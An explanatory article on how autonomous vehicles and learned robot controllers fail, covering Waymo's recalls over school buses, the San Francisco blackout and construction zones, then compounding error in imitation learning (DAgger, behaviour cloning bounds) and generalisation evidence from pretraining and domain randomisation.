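Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, Waymo cars began driving on too early after stopping for such buses. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator.

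Waymo's software already had a feature that moved the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes register that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the road. Separate tests of the rule to wait for school buses and the rule to clear the way might have missed the fault, because the two rules conflicted only under the new prediction method.

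Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated the cars so that staying stopped for a school bus took precedence. Its later recall of all 3,067 affected vehicles was only a formal report, because the cars already had the new software. Waymo reported 12 traffic citations but no collisions connected with the fault. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, claimed the update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses.

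The school district in Austin, Texas, was less confident in Waymo's fix. According to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), the district had counted 20 citations between the start of the school year and 1 December, the latest of them after the update. Waymo therefore attributed at most 12 of the 20 to the fault it had fixed. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during school-bus hours, and Waymo refused.

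A driverless car can also pass a school bus illegally because a remote worker gives it a wrong answer. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal accident investigator, gives a preliminary account of one such incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

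The car stopped correctly but drove on after human advice. If the software treated the human's answer as settling whether the bus was loading, the November update could not have prevented the mistake, because a rule about active school buses has no effect once the system has concluded that the bus is not active.

In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked. The investigation covered 2,895 cars, and most of the incidents NHTSA had collected came after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. Both statements can be true if most of the later incidents happened in winter. But a citation requires a camera or a police officer to record the violation, so the absence of citations is weaker evidence than a count of every encounter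 with a bus would be. NHTSA has not yet established what caused the incidents after the update.

### Too many questions at once

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car could also request confirmation from remote staff that it was safe to go. The cars sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and some cars blocked intersections while they waited. Waymo paused the service, told the cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves.

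The rule for dark signals was right, and the cars could usually apply it, but too few remote workers were available to answer their requests for confirmation. Waymo published the number of signals but not the number of requests, the number of remote workers or how long the cars waited, so the following calculation uses invented figures.

Suppose 800 cars each ask for help about once every two hours, for an average of 400 requests an hour. If their problems are independent, the hourly total typically varies by about √400 = 20 and will almost always be between 340 and 460. Eight workers who take 30 seconds per answer can handle 8 × 120 = 960 requests an hour, more than twice the average.

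In the blackout, each moving car asks three times an hour, so the whole fleet would generate 2,400 requests. A waiting car asks nothing more, which stops the queue from growing for ever. The queue settles when the cars still driving, D, send requests exactly as fast as the workers answer them:

3D = 960, so D = 320.

The other 480 cars are standing still. Since the workers answer 960 requests an hour, each car waits 480/960 of an hour, or 30 minutes. On an ordinary day it would get an answer in about 30 seconds.

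A large fleet normally makes demand easier to predict because independent problems average out. This doesn't happen in a blackout, which gives hundreds of cars the same problem at the same time. The fleet was not ready for thousands of dark signals, even though each car had a suitable response to one.

Waymo's remedy is to have its cars request confirmation less often. It says it introduced the confirmations as a precaution during its early deployment, and that they worked in smaller outages. The cars now receive information about regional power cuts so that they can cross intersections "more decisively". Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants the government to regulate remote operations and require backup staff, Cyprus Mail reports.

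In the invented example, doubling the number of workers would cut the wait to 5 minutes, and halving the number of requests per car would cut it to 10. Backup staff would have little to do on most days, and with fewer confirmations, nobody would check some crossings where a person might have caught a mistake. Koopman told the same newspaper that regulators should demand proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake. Extra workers would be of little use in an earthquake if the cars had lost their network connection.

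The calculation also leaves out how the cars affect one another. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so remote staff might have to free them in a particular order. Coordinating this is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately.

Remote assistance came too late in the Cruise crash, was in short supply during the blackout, and was wrong at the Austin school bus. A company can hire more remote workers, but it also has to program its cars to wait for their answers and to do something safe if none comes.

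### When police and road crews change the rules

Some people, such as police officers and road crews, have the authority to suspend traffic rules. An officer can hold back traffic at a green light, and a road crew can close a lane that every map shows as open. A driverless car's software has to recognise the instruction, give it priority over the usual rule and determine when it ends.

On 8 May 2026, an officer directing traffic at an intersection gave a Waymo car a hand signal to stop, and it stopped. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, the intersection appeared clear, and the car moved forward and collided with another vehicle. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports this from Waymo's recall filing. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* describes what is probably the same crash, in Austin at 8 mph, with property damage but no reported injuries.

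The officer had not withdrawn the instruction, but the car had no view of the officer, a case of partial observability. Waymo finished updating its software on 6 November and filed the recall on 19 November.

Also on 6 November, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to get past a rolling roadblock, which the California Highway Patrol calls a "traffic break". In a traffic break, patrol cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back while crews clear the road ahead. Several officers had to block the Waymo car with their cruisers, according to the Highway Patrol's account in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026).

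Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls that he had never heard of a traffic break when he first drove into one, but slowed down and stayed behind the police anyway. He concludes that driving is social behaviour as well as a matter of rules. An engineer could write a rule against overtaking a police car that is weaving across the lanes with its lights on, but it would cover only that kind of encounter. Hogan also asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer, or if the police direct it onto a road where it isn't allowed to drive.

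In April 2026, six driverless Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed these errors to its software wrongly prioritising other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". It recalled 3,871 cars. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made more remote assistance available in case a car still entered a zone.

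On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Six days later, the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from all California freeways. It called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said the incidents had continued despite the earlier corrections, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway service in its other markets too.

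Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that Waymo called the Route 101 episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said they had involved no injuries or collisions. But the second recall that it filed on 19 November lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to AutoSpies. Eleven incidents in 40 days suggest a persistent problem, though Waymo has not said how many closed lanes its cars handled correctly over the same period, so the failure rate is unclear. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall.

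### Which part failed?

The public record rarely supports counting these cases as evidence against either written rules or learned components. The school-bus filing, one of the more specific, identifies a changed prediction method and a feature that acted on the predictions, but it does not specify whether engineers wrote the feature as a rule or training produced it. Even if the predictions came from a learned model and the feature was a written rule, the fault was in how the two worked together.

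The "and/or" in the June filing on construction zones leaves unclear whether the cars had a problem with perception, with their priorities, or both. They may have failed to recognise a row of cones, or recognised the cones but driven between them to avoid something else. Waymo changed both perception and priorities at once, so the later incidents don't show which change was inadequate.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo stated that on faster roads a car might detect a lane too flooded to cross and slow down but not stop. In such cases the car detected the hazard but responded inadequately. There is no comparable public explanation for the rolling roadblock. The car may have failed to recognise the patrol cars as police, or it may have recognised them and treated them as slow traffic.

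An engineer can add a missing rule, but a new rule about construction zones won't help a car that doesn't detect the zone. If a problem returns after an update, that doesn't prove the update failed, since the new incidents may have a different cause, as the one on 12 January apparently did.

Waymo calls its November recalls "standard steps" in refining its technology, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Wilson (2026), in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, reports that the company also argues that recall procedures do not suit continually updated software. Waymo can correct a known fault across its whole fleet within weeks, which no company could do with human drivers. But a faulty update also reaches the whole fleet, and the August release put the school-bus error into some 3,000 cars.

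For the DMV to lift its freeway ban, Waymo has to provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. The DMV has not made a diagnosis a condition of lifting the ban, so Waymo might meet the requirement without ever disclosing which part was at fault.

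## How small errors grow in controllers trained by imitation

The public record on robotaxis rarely shows whether a learned component failed, let alone how. Researchers can examine a learned controller more closely in a simulator or on paper, where they know exactly which demonstrations it was trained on. They have found that a policy can copy an expert almost perfectly and still fail at the task, even without a locked door or a rolling roadblock, because its own small mistakes lead it into situations the expert never encountered.

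Suppose a person teleoperates the kitchen robot through 1,000 cupboard openings and always brings the gripper straight to the handle. A policy trained on recordings of these openings usually does the same, but once it stops the gripper two centimetres too far to the left. No recording shows a gripper there, so the policy's next action is unreliable. It may close the fingers on nothing or move the gripper further left, even farther from the recorded positions. Researchers call this growth of small mistakes compounding error. Another 1,000 recordings of the same kind would hardly help, because they would also show the gripper going straight to the handle.

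Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, observed this in two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a simple controller learned to steer from a human player's laps on a track that floats in space. Training on more laps did not reduce how often it fell off, because the player's laps were very similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a good distance, so a controller that ended up right against one often stayed stuck.

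### The quadratic bound

The horizon T is the number of steps in a run. The per-step error ε is the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert visits. A developer can estimate ε by testing the policy on demonstrations kept back from training. Let every step cost between 0 and 1, and let J(π) be the expected total cost of a run under policy π, with π* standing for the expert. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that

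J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

In outline, the argument goes as follows.

1. Until the policy first disagrees with the expert, it visits the same states as the expert would, so ε describes its error rate there.
2. The chance of a disagreement somewhere in the run is at most the sum of the chances at each step, which is Tε.
3. After a disagreement, ε gives no information about the policy, which may pay the full cost at every step. That adds at most T.

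Multiplying the chance Tε by the cost T gives T²ε. The argument assumes that each step has a limited cost, that an action either matches the expert's or does not, and that the robot works in the same conditions as during the demonstrations. It does not assume that errors are independent.

The bound is pessimistic because it allows for no recovery, but Ross and colleagues cite problems in which total error does grow quadratically when ε is small. In one, a program predicts a sequence using its previous prediction as input, so one wrong prediction tends to cause another. With an error rate of 0.01 on correct inputs, their formula gives about 29 mistakes in a sequence of 100, instead of the one expected if mistakes did not cause others.

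### Accuracy and recovery

If a policy makes an error with probability 0.01 at each step, independently of earlier steps, its chance of completing a 100-step run without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

If the robot cannot recover, every step from the first error onwards costs 1. The expected cost is then the sum, over all the steps, of the chance that an error has already happened:

(1 − 0.99) + (1 − 0.99²) + … + (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 37

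If the robot repairs each error at the next step, an error costs 1 and has no further effect. The expected cost is 100 × 0.01 = 1. The policy is equally accurate in both cases, and the whole difference comes from recovery. (The chance of 37 per cent and the cost of 37 match only because T is 100 and Tε is 1.)

| Error per step | Steps | Expected cost without recovery | Expected cost with repair at the next step |
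|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 37 | 1 |
| 0.005 | 100 | 22 | 0.5 |
| 0.0002 | 100 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 114 | 2 |
| 0.0002 | 200 | 4 | 0.04 |

If the controller cannot recover from errors, halving the error rate only reduces the cost from 37 to 22. To reduce the cost to 1 through accuracy alone, a developer would have to cut the error rate fiftyfold, to one in 5,000 steps. Doubling the length of the run roughly triples the cost at the highest error rate and quadruples it at the lowest, where the growth is close to quadratic.

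### DAgger

Demonstrations by a skilled expert contain few mistakes, so they rarely show how to recover from one. Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for "Dataset Aggregation", in which the policy makes mistakes and the expert then says what it should have done.

1. The expert performs the task, and training fits a policy to the recorded states and actions.
2. The policy controls the robot and goes wherever its errors take it.
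3. For every state the policy visited, the expert gives the action that would have been right there.
4. Training fits a new policy to these answers and all the earlier data together.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

The expert can also take over at randomly chosen steps in the early rounds, because a poor policy may otherwise spend most of its time in states that a better one would never reach.

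In the kart game, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 data points. After 15 rounds, the policy never fell off the track. SMILe, an earlier method that picks at random among several policies, still produced about two falls per lap after 20 rounds. In the Mario game, the best version of DAgger did better than the other methods but still did not finish every stage. It travelled 3,030 units on average, on stages about 4,250 units long.

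DAgger's bound is linear in the horizon because it measures ε on the policy's own states. If the policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states it visits itself, a run contains Tε disagreements on average, including any that follow earlier mistakes. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

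The proof starts with a run that the expert controls throughout, then gives the policy control of the first step, the first two steps, and so on. Each extra step adds at most u times the chance that the policy disagrees with the expert at that step, so the total over all T steps is at most uTε.

If the expert can always get back on course within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to T. But if a mistake is beyond repair, u can be as large as T. An expert can realign a gripper that is two centimetres off, but can't restore a cup that has broken. DAgger can teach a policy to recover when recovery is possible, but when it isn't, the bound is again quadratic in T.

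The algorithm also has to find a policy with a low error on the states that policy itself reaches. The proof shows that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies comes close to the error that the best single policy would have on all the collected data. This guarantee is of little use if no available policy can fit the expert's answers, for example because the expert relied on something the robot's camera doesn't show. The proof also requires a strongly convex loss, which roughly means a training objective shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and neural networks generally don't have one.

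DAgger is difficult to use in practice because the expert has to give the correct action for thousands of states that the policy reached. A human expert has to say how far to turn the joystick without feeling the effect of the turn. In the Mario game, the expert was a planning program that could choose actions easily because it had full access to the game's internal state. The robot also has to run a half-trained policy, and the resulting mistakes are harmless in a game but may be dangerous with a car, or with a heavy arm near a child.

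### When plain imitation avoids the quadratic cost

Most developers therefore still train on a fixed set of recordings, a method called behaviour cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the method's total error does not always grow with the square of the task's length.

In their version, the policy assigns a probability to each possible action. Training minimises the logarithmic loss, which is the sum of log(1/π(a | x)) over all recorded states x and expert actions a. A policy incurs a heavy penalty if it gives a low probability to something the expert did. Let n be the number of demonstrations, |Π| the number of candidate policies from which training selects, and R the largest total reward that a run can earn. With probability at least 1 − δ, the trained policy's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

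8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

This formula does not include the horizon. With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the shortfall is at most about 8.5 per cent of R, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000. If every step can earn a reward of 1, then R = T and this bound grows linearly with the horizon.

This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's result. They start from ε, the error rate at an average step, and multiply it by T twice, once for the number of chances to make a first error and once for the cost that may follow. Foster and colleagues directly bound the chance that a whole run contains any disagreement, so they multiply only by the cost. The two approaches can give very different results if the errors are concentrated in a few runs. A policy that gets every step wrong in 1 per cent of runs has ε = 0.01, but 99 per cent of its runs contain no error at all. The older theorem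 remains correct when a developer knows only a policy's ε.

The favourable result holds under three conditions:

- The candidates include a policy that acts exactly as the expert does.
- The expert always takes the same action in the same state. If the expert's actions vary at random, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with the square of the horizon.
- The policy uses the same parameters at every step, as most neural-network policies do. If training fits a separate policy to each step, the quadratic cost can return, and DAgger can do better.

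Under these conditions, and without further assumptions about the candidates, no method that questions the expert during training can improve on the linear growth in general. But real demonstrations may not meet these conditions. People open the same cupboard in different ways on different days, and they may react to a noise that the robot has no sensor for. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that such practical considerations may give interactive methods an advantage that their theorem does not capture. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, which used trained policies as experts, the shortfall did not grow with the horizon.

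### Exponential growth with continuous actions

In these bounds, each action is either right or wrong, which suits a game with a few buttons. But a robot arm's commands are continuous quantities, such as a displacement of 3.2 millimetres. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, point out that a policy can learn to match such commands very closely but practically never exactly. They describe a simple learning problem in which the size of the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the expected share of wrong answers stays at 100 per cent. With ε = 1, the quadratic bound is true but useless, and so is the linear bound of Foster and colleagues.

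Measuring the size of errors makes more sense, but by that measure a small error can compound at every step. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that in some tasks the controller's error in use grows at least in proportion to 1.05ᵀ times its error on the demonstrations, up to a ceiling, where T is the number of steps. A factor of 1.05 per step turns a deviation of one millimetre into 13 centimetres after 100 steps.

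The imperfect copy of the expert makes these systems unstable, which is surprising because the tasks look easy. The systems are stable both when the controller does nothing and when the expert is in control, meaning that the effects of a small push die out quickly.

The core of the proof is a pair of systems that look identical in the demonstrations. Each has two coordinates, which one can picture as forward and sideways. The expert only ever moves forward and back, so the recordings don't reveal how to respond to a sideways deviation. Let a be the policy's sideways command per unit of sideways deviation. For one choice of the constants in the proof, a policy that matches the recordings multiplies the deviation at each step by

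1.5 + a in one system, and a − 0.875 in the other.

The deviation shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1. That interval is 2 wide, but the two systems' factors always differ by 2.375, so no value of a works in both. The best compromise is a = −0.3125, which makes the deviation about 19 per cent larger at every step in either system, and 31 times as large after 20 steps. An expert who knows which system it is would use −1.5 or 0.875 and remove the deviation at once. A controller that did nothing would also be safe. In the second system, a sideways deviation shrinks by an eighth at every step without any correction. In the first, it would grow by half at every step on its own, but an interaction with the forward coordinate makes it die out. By copying the expert's visible behaviour, the policy cancels this interaction.

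The theorem covers every training method that uses only recordings of the expert, if the learner does not know the system's dynamics and produces a "simple" policy. A simple policy responds smoothly to the current state alone, and any randomness in it is the same in every state. If the system is also unstable when left alone, the error on some tasks grows like 2ᵀ, again up to a ceiling, whether or not the policy is simple.

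The researchers constructed these worst cases for the proof, so these examples do not establish how errors grow in ordinary robot tasks. The simulated walker that Foster and colleagues tested also has continuous actions, but its results did not deteriorate as the horizon grew.

In an experiment on the constructed system, the policy's error on held-out demonstrations fell during training while its error in use rose. A developer who checked only the held-out demonstrations would have concluded that the policy was improving. Random commands did better than every trained policy because the system damped their effects.

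Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that the error of plain behaviour cloning grows only linearly with the horizon if the expert keeps the system stable, the policies are smooth and the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out around the usual path. This holds even for systems that are unstable without the expert.

### Action chunks and perturbed demonstrations

Roboticists had ways of limiting compounding error before anyone could fully explain why they worked. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) analysed two of these methods, which work under different conditions.

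**Action chunks.** Many recent policies output a short sequence of actions, called a chunk, which the robot carries out before it takes in a new observation. In the stable systems described above, this can limit the growth of errors even though the robot ignores its sensors for several steps. The policy's wrong reactions cause the growth, and the policy does not react during a chunk, so the system's own stability has time to shrink the deviation.

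In a simplified example, suppose a wrong reaction enlarges a deviation fivefold and the arm's built-in position control then removes 10 per cent of what remains at each step. After 16 steps the deviation is smaller than before the reaction, since 5 × 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.93. If the reaction enlarged it fiftyfold, the chunk would need 38 steps. The required length grows only with the logarithm of the enlargement. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with a long enough chunk, the error in use is at most a constant times the error on the demonstrations, however long the task lasts.

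This guarantee holds only if the system is stable without the policy and the trained policy is stable in the imagined version of the system from which it derives its chunks. Robot arms often meet the first requirement because the policy only specifies where the gripper should go, and a fast low-level controller moves it there. In a simulated tool-hanging task, carrying out slightly longer chunks greatly increased the success rate. The policy had complete information about the state, so the improvement did not come from compensating for missing observations. Predicting many actions but carrying out only the first does not give the same protection. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that is not stable without the policy, chunks made the results much worse. Even where chunks help, the robot responds late to anything that happens during one.

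**Perturbed demonstrations.** For systems that are unstable by themselves, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding a small random disturbance to each of the expert's commands during the demonstration. The motors carry out the disturbed command, but the software records the one the expert intended. If a disturbance pushes the gripper to the left, the next recorded command moves it back to the right. The demonstrations then contain small deviations and their corrections, and the expert doesn't have to answer questions afterwards.

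Purely random disturbances to the motor commands are enough because a policy's own errors also reach the robot through those commands. The disturbances therefore spread the demonstrations most widely in the directions in which such errors grow fastest. When half the demonstrations are disturbed and half are normal, the bound on the error in use grows linearly with the horizon instead of exponentially. The normal half is necessary because disturbed runs drift slightly from the usual path, and a policy trained only on them may never learn that path exactly.

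The theorem assumes that the system and the policies respond smoothly, that the disturbances are not too large, and that the expert can recover from small pushes. This last condition resembles DAgger's requirement that u be small. The theorem is consistent with the one about unstable systems because that one applies only to recordings of an undisturbed expert.

On HalfCheetah, the method did about as well as DAgger. Recording the disturbed commands instead of the intended ones failed catastrophically when the disturbances were large, because the policy learned to imitate the noise. The experts in these experiments were trained policies in a simulator, where repeated disturbances do no harm. Zhang and colleagues caution that random disturbances may be undesirable for highly dexterous work. They would probably also make it harder for a person to teleoperate a robot carrying a full cup.

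### A change in the world

All these theorems concern drift caused by the policy's own errors. They assume that the robot works under the same dynamics as the expert did. If somebody locks the cupboard after the demonstrations, this assumption fails, and the error measured on those demonstrations does not predict what the policy will do at the locked door.

The remedies have the same limit. A policy can learn from perturbed demonstrations how to bring the gripper back when it is two centimetres too far left, but disturbing the motors will not produce a demonstration of fetching a key. With DAgger, the expert can show what to do about a locked door only if the door is locked in one of the training rounds. A policy that reliably corrects its own slips may therefore still move the gripper accurately to the handle of a locked door and keep pulling until the run ends.

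## How far learned controllers carry over to new places, objects and bodies

A household robot has to work in kitchens where nobody recorded a demonstration. A cupboard there may have a different colour, a higher handle and a stiffer hinge than the ones in the demonstrations. Researchers say a policy generalises if it still succeeds under such changes. But a robot can succeed in one new kitchen for reasons that give no assurance it will succeed in the next.

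### Interpolation, extrapolation and shortcuts

Suppose the cupboard handles in the training kitchens were between 80 and 120 centimetres above the floor. Opening a cupboard with its handle at 100 centimetres requires interpolation, which means working between the training examples. A handle at 140 centimetres requires extrapolation, which means going beyond them. Neural networks are usually better at interpolation, because examples on both sides guide the output.

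Kitchens differ in many ways at once. If a new kitchen comes from the same population as n training kitchens, the chance that a given measurement lies outside their range is 2/(n + 1), or about 2 per cent for 100 kitchens. With 50 independent measurements, the chance that all of them lie inside is (1 − 2/101)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.37, so nearly two-thirds of new kitchens would be outside the training range in some respect. Many of these differences, such as ceiling height, don't matter for opening a cupboard. Whether a policy has to extrapolate depends on which features it uses, and a successful run doesn't show which features those are.

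Shortcut learning occurs when a policy learns to rely on a feature that accompanies the right action in the training data but doesn't make that action right. If the cupboard was to the left of the fridge in every training kitchen, a policy could succeed by always reaching to the left of the fridge. It would also succeed in a new home with the same arrangement, but fail in one where the cupboard is on the right. Training doesn't remove the shortcut, because the shortcut causes no errors on the training recordings.

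Success in a new home therefore doesn't show whether a policy recognises cupboards or only finds fridges. A tester can find out by moving the cupboard and leaving everything else in place.

### What can change

| Change | Example in the kitchen | What a suitable policy does |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | The door is green instead of white | Acts as before |
| Objects | The cup has no handle | Uses a different grasp |
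| Layout | The cupboard is to the right of the fridge | Finds it by sight |
| Instruction | The owner says "put away the thing I drink tea from" | Connects the words to the cup |
| Dynamics | The hinge is stiff | Pulls harder |
| Body | The robot has a longer arm | Sends different motor commands for the same movement |

A policy can carry over well in one of these respects and badly in another. A camera can show that a door is green before the robot moves, but a stiff hinge usually becomes apparent only when the robot pulls. Training on more varied images may therefore prepare a policy for doors of a new colour without preparing it for stiff hinges.

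### Varied data and pretraining

Variety in the training recordings can matter more than quantity. If a policy has learned to find the cupboard by reaching to the left of the fridge, another thousand recordings from the same kitchens would not correct it. If the recordings also include kitchens with the cupboard on the right, reaching left produces errors during training, which shift the policy towards a feature that works in all the recordings, such as the look of the cupboard door.

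In 2024, Fanqi Lin and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested how well learned controllers worked on real robots in new places and with new objects. Performance in new places improved roughly as a power law in the number of training environments and objects, so each doubling removed a similar fraction of the remaining error. Extra demonstrations in the same environment soon made little difference. Four people collected enough varied data in one afternoon for the controllers to succeed about 90 per cent of the time on two tasks in new places with new objects.

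Pretraining extends the idea to data from other sources. Developers first train a network on a large mixed collection, then fine-tune it for particular tasks on a smaller set. In April 2025, the American company Physical Intelligence introduced π0.5, a VLA for wheeled robots with arms that do household jobs in homes that were not in the training data. Only about 400 hours of its data came from robots of this kind. To find out what the rest contributed, the company trained versions without some of it. The "follow rate" in the results is how often the robot went for the item named in the instruction.

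| Training data | Success, familiar items | Follow rate, familiar items | Follow rate, unfamiliar items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 86% | 94% |
| Without web pictures and text | 82% | 86% | 80% |
| Without the earlier data from other types of robot | 67% | 74% | 67% |
| Without data from non-mobile robots in many other homes | 57% | 66% | 33% |

The web data made almost no difference with familiar objects but helped with unfamiliar ones, perhaps because it linked names to objects that no robot in the data had handled. Leaving out the data from the many other homes hurt performance most. But each omission also reduced the total amount of data, so the results don't isolate the effect of variety.

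The table also shows that data from one robot can help another, which is different from a policy controlling an unfamiliar body without preparation. Physical Intelligence later compared its models' internal representations of human and robot recordings. With little or no pretraining, the two formed separate groups. With larger and more diverse robot pretraining, they aligned much more closely, even though the human recordings were used only in fine-tuning and were the same in every case. Adding the human recordings then nearly doubled performance in some situations that appeared only in those recordings. A plausible explanation is that the network had learned to represent what happens to an object in a similar way whether a hand or a gripper moves it.

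### Helix 2.5 in 30 homes

Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, relies heavily on human video. On 17 September 2026 it presented Helix 2.5, a model trained from random initial values on Index, Figure's collection of recordings of everyday human activity. Engineers then fine-tuned the model separately to tidy toys, fold towels and make beds. None of the test homes or objects had appeared in training, but each resulting policy had been trained on its task elsewhere. "Zero-shot" here therefore means that the homes and objects were new, not that the robot worked out how to make a bed from an instruction alone.

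Figure tested the policies in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The robots used the homes' own beds and sofas, with toys, towels and bedding that Figure had set aside. An AI model checked that none of these objects appeared in the task data, and people reviewed the result. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), Figure fixed the scoring rules in advance and evaluated the runs blind. A run counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task within the time limits and nobody had to intervene for safety.

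Figure compared Helix 2.5 with a network that had the same design and task training but no pretraining on Index. The counts are in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a post on the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR.

| Task | Required for success | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towels | Four folded towels in a basket | 12 of 140 | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Toys | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 7 of 140 | 56 of 140 (40%) |
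| Beds | Two pillows and both duvet corners in place, duvet smooth | 16 of 140 | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| Total | | 35 of 420 | 237 of 420 (56%) |

The company Figure gives the total without Index as 9 per cent, though 35 of 420 is 8.3 per cent. Gulf News notes that the company's numbers have not been independently peer reviewed.

The comparison is good evidence that pretraining on Index helped, because everything else stayed the same, but it doesn't show that Index is better than other kinds of pretraining. The previous model, Helix 02, started from a network already trained on pictures and text. A version of Helix 2.5 with that starting point would have been a stronger baseline than one starting from random values. The check for repeated objects covered only the task data, so similar towels may well appear in Index. The homes may not have been very unusual either. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版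 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) says they still looked like 30 well-lit show homes.

Scoring whole tasks makes small differences in reliability per object look large. If a robot handles each of 14 toys independently with the same chance of success p, completing 40 per cent of runs requires p¹⁴ = 0.40, or p ≈ 0.94. For the version without Index, which completed 5 per cent, p ≈ 0.81. Pretraining would therefore have reduced the failure rate per toy from 19 to 6 per cent. To complete 90 per cent of runs, the robot would have to fail on fewer than one toy in 100.

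Figure also claims to have found a scaling law, a regular relation between the amount of pretraining data and performance. It trained networks on one, two, four and eight portions of Index. The error in predicting the robot's next action fell with each doubling, and the fourth result was close to the value extrapolated from the first three. However, Simchowitz and colleagues showed on a constructed system that this kind of error can fall while the policy gets worse in use. Figure's controlled comparison of success in real homes has only two points, with and without Index, which is too few to establish a scaling law.

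### Varied simulation

Developers can also create variety in a simulator. In domain randomisation, the software changes the simulated world from one practice run to the next, for example by altering colours, friction, weights and motor delays. If ξ stands for these settings and P for the distribution from which the software draws them, training looks for the policy π with the highest average reward:

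maximise E over ξ ~ P of J(π, ξ)

Here J(π, ξ) is the policy's total reward in the world with settings ξ. No simulator matches reality exactly, but if the simulated variations are wide enough, the real robot may behave like one more of them.

In 2019, OpenAI used this method to train a robot hand to turn a Rubik's Cube. A conventional program worked out which faces to turn, and the learned policy controlled the fingers. The simulator began with one value for each property, such as the size of the cube, and widened a property's range whenever the policy did well at the edge of that range. The real hand succeeded in 60 per cent of attempts on scrambles that needed 15 face rotations, but in only 20 per cent on the hardest scrambles, which needed 26.

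The team also put a rubber glove on the hand, tied two of its fingers together and prodded the cube with a toy giraffe. The hand could still make most of the required movements, though less well than usual. The toy was not in the simulator, but the hand had practised there with many kinds of friction and with random pushes, and a push from the toy has much the same effect on the cube. The engineers therefore didn't have to foresee each disturbance, as long as the simulation included others with similar effects.

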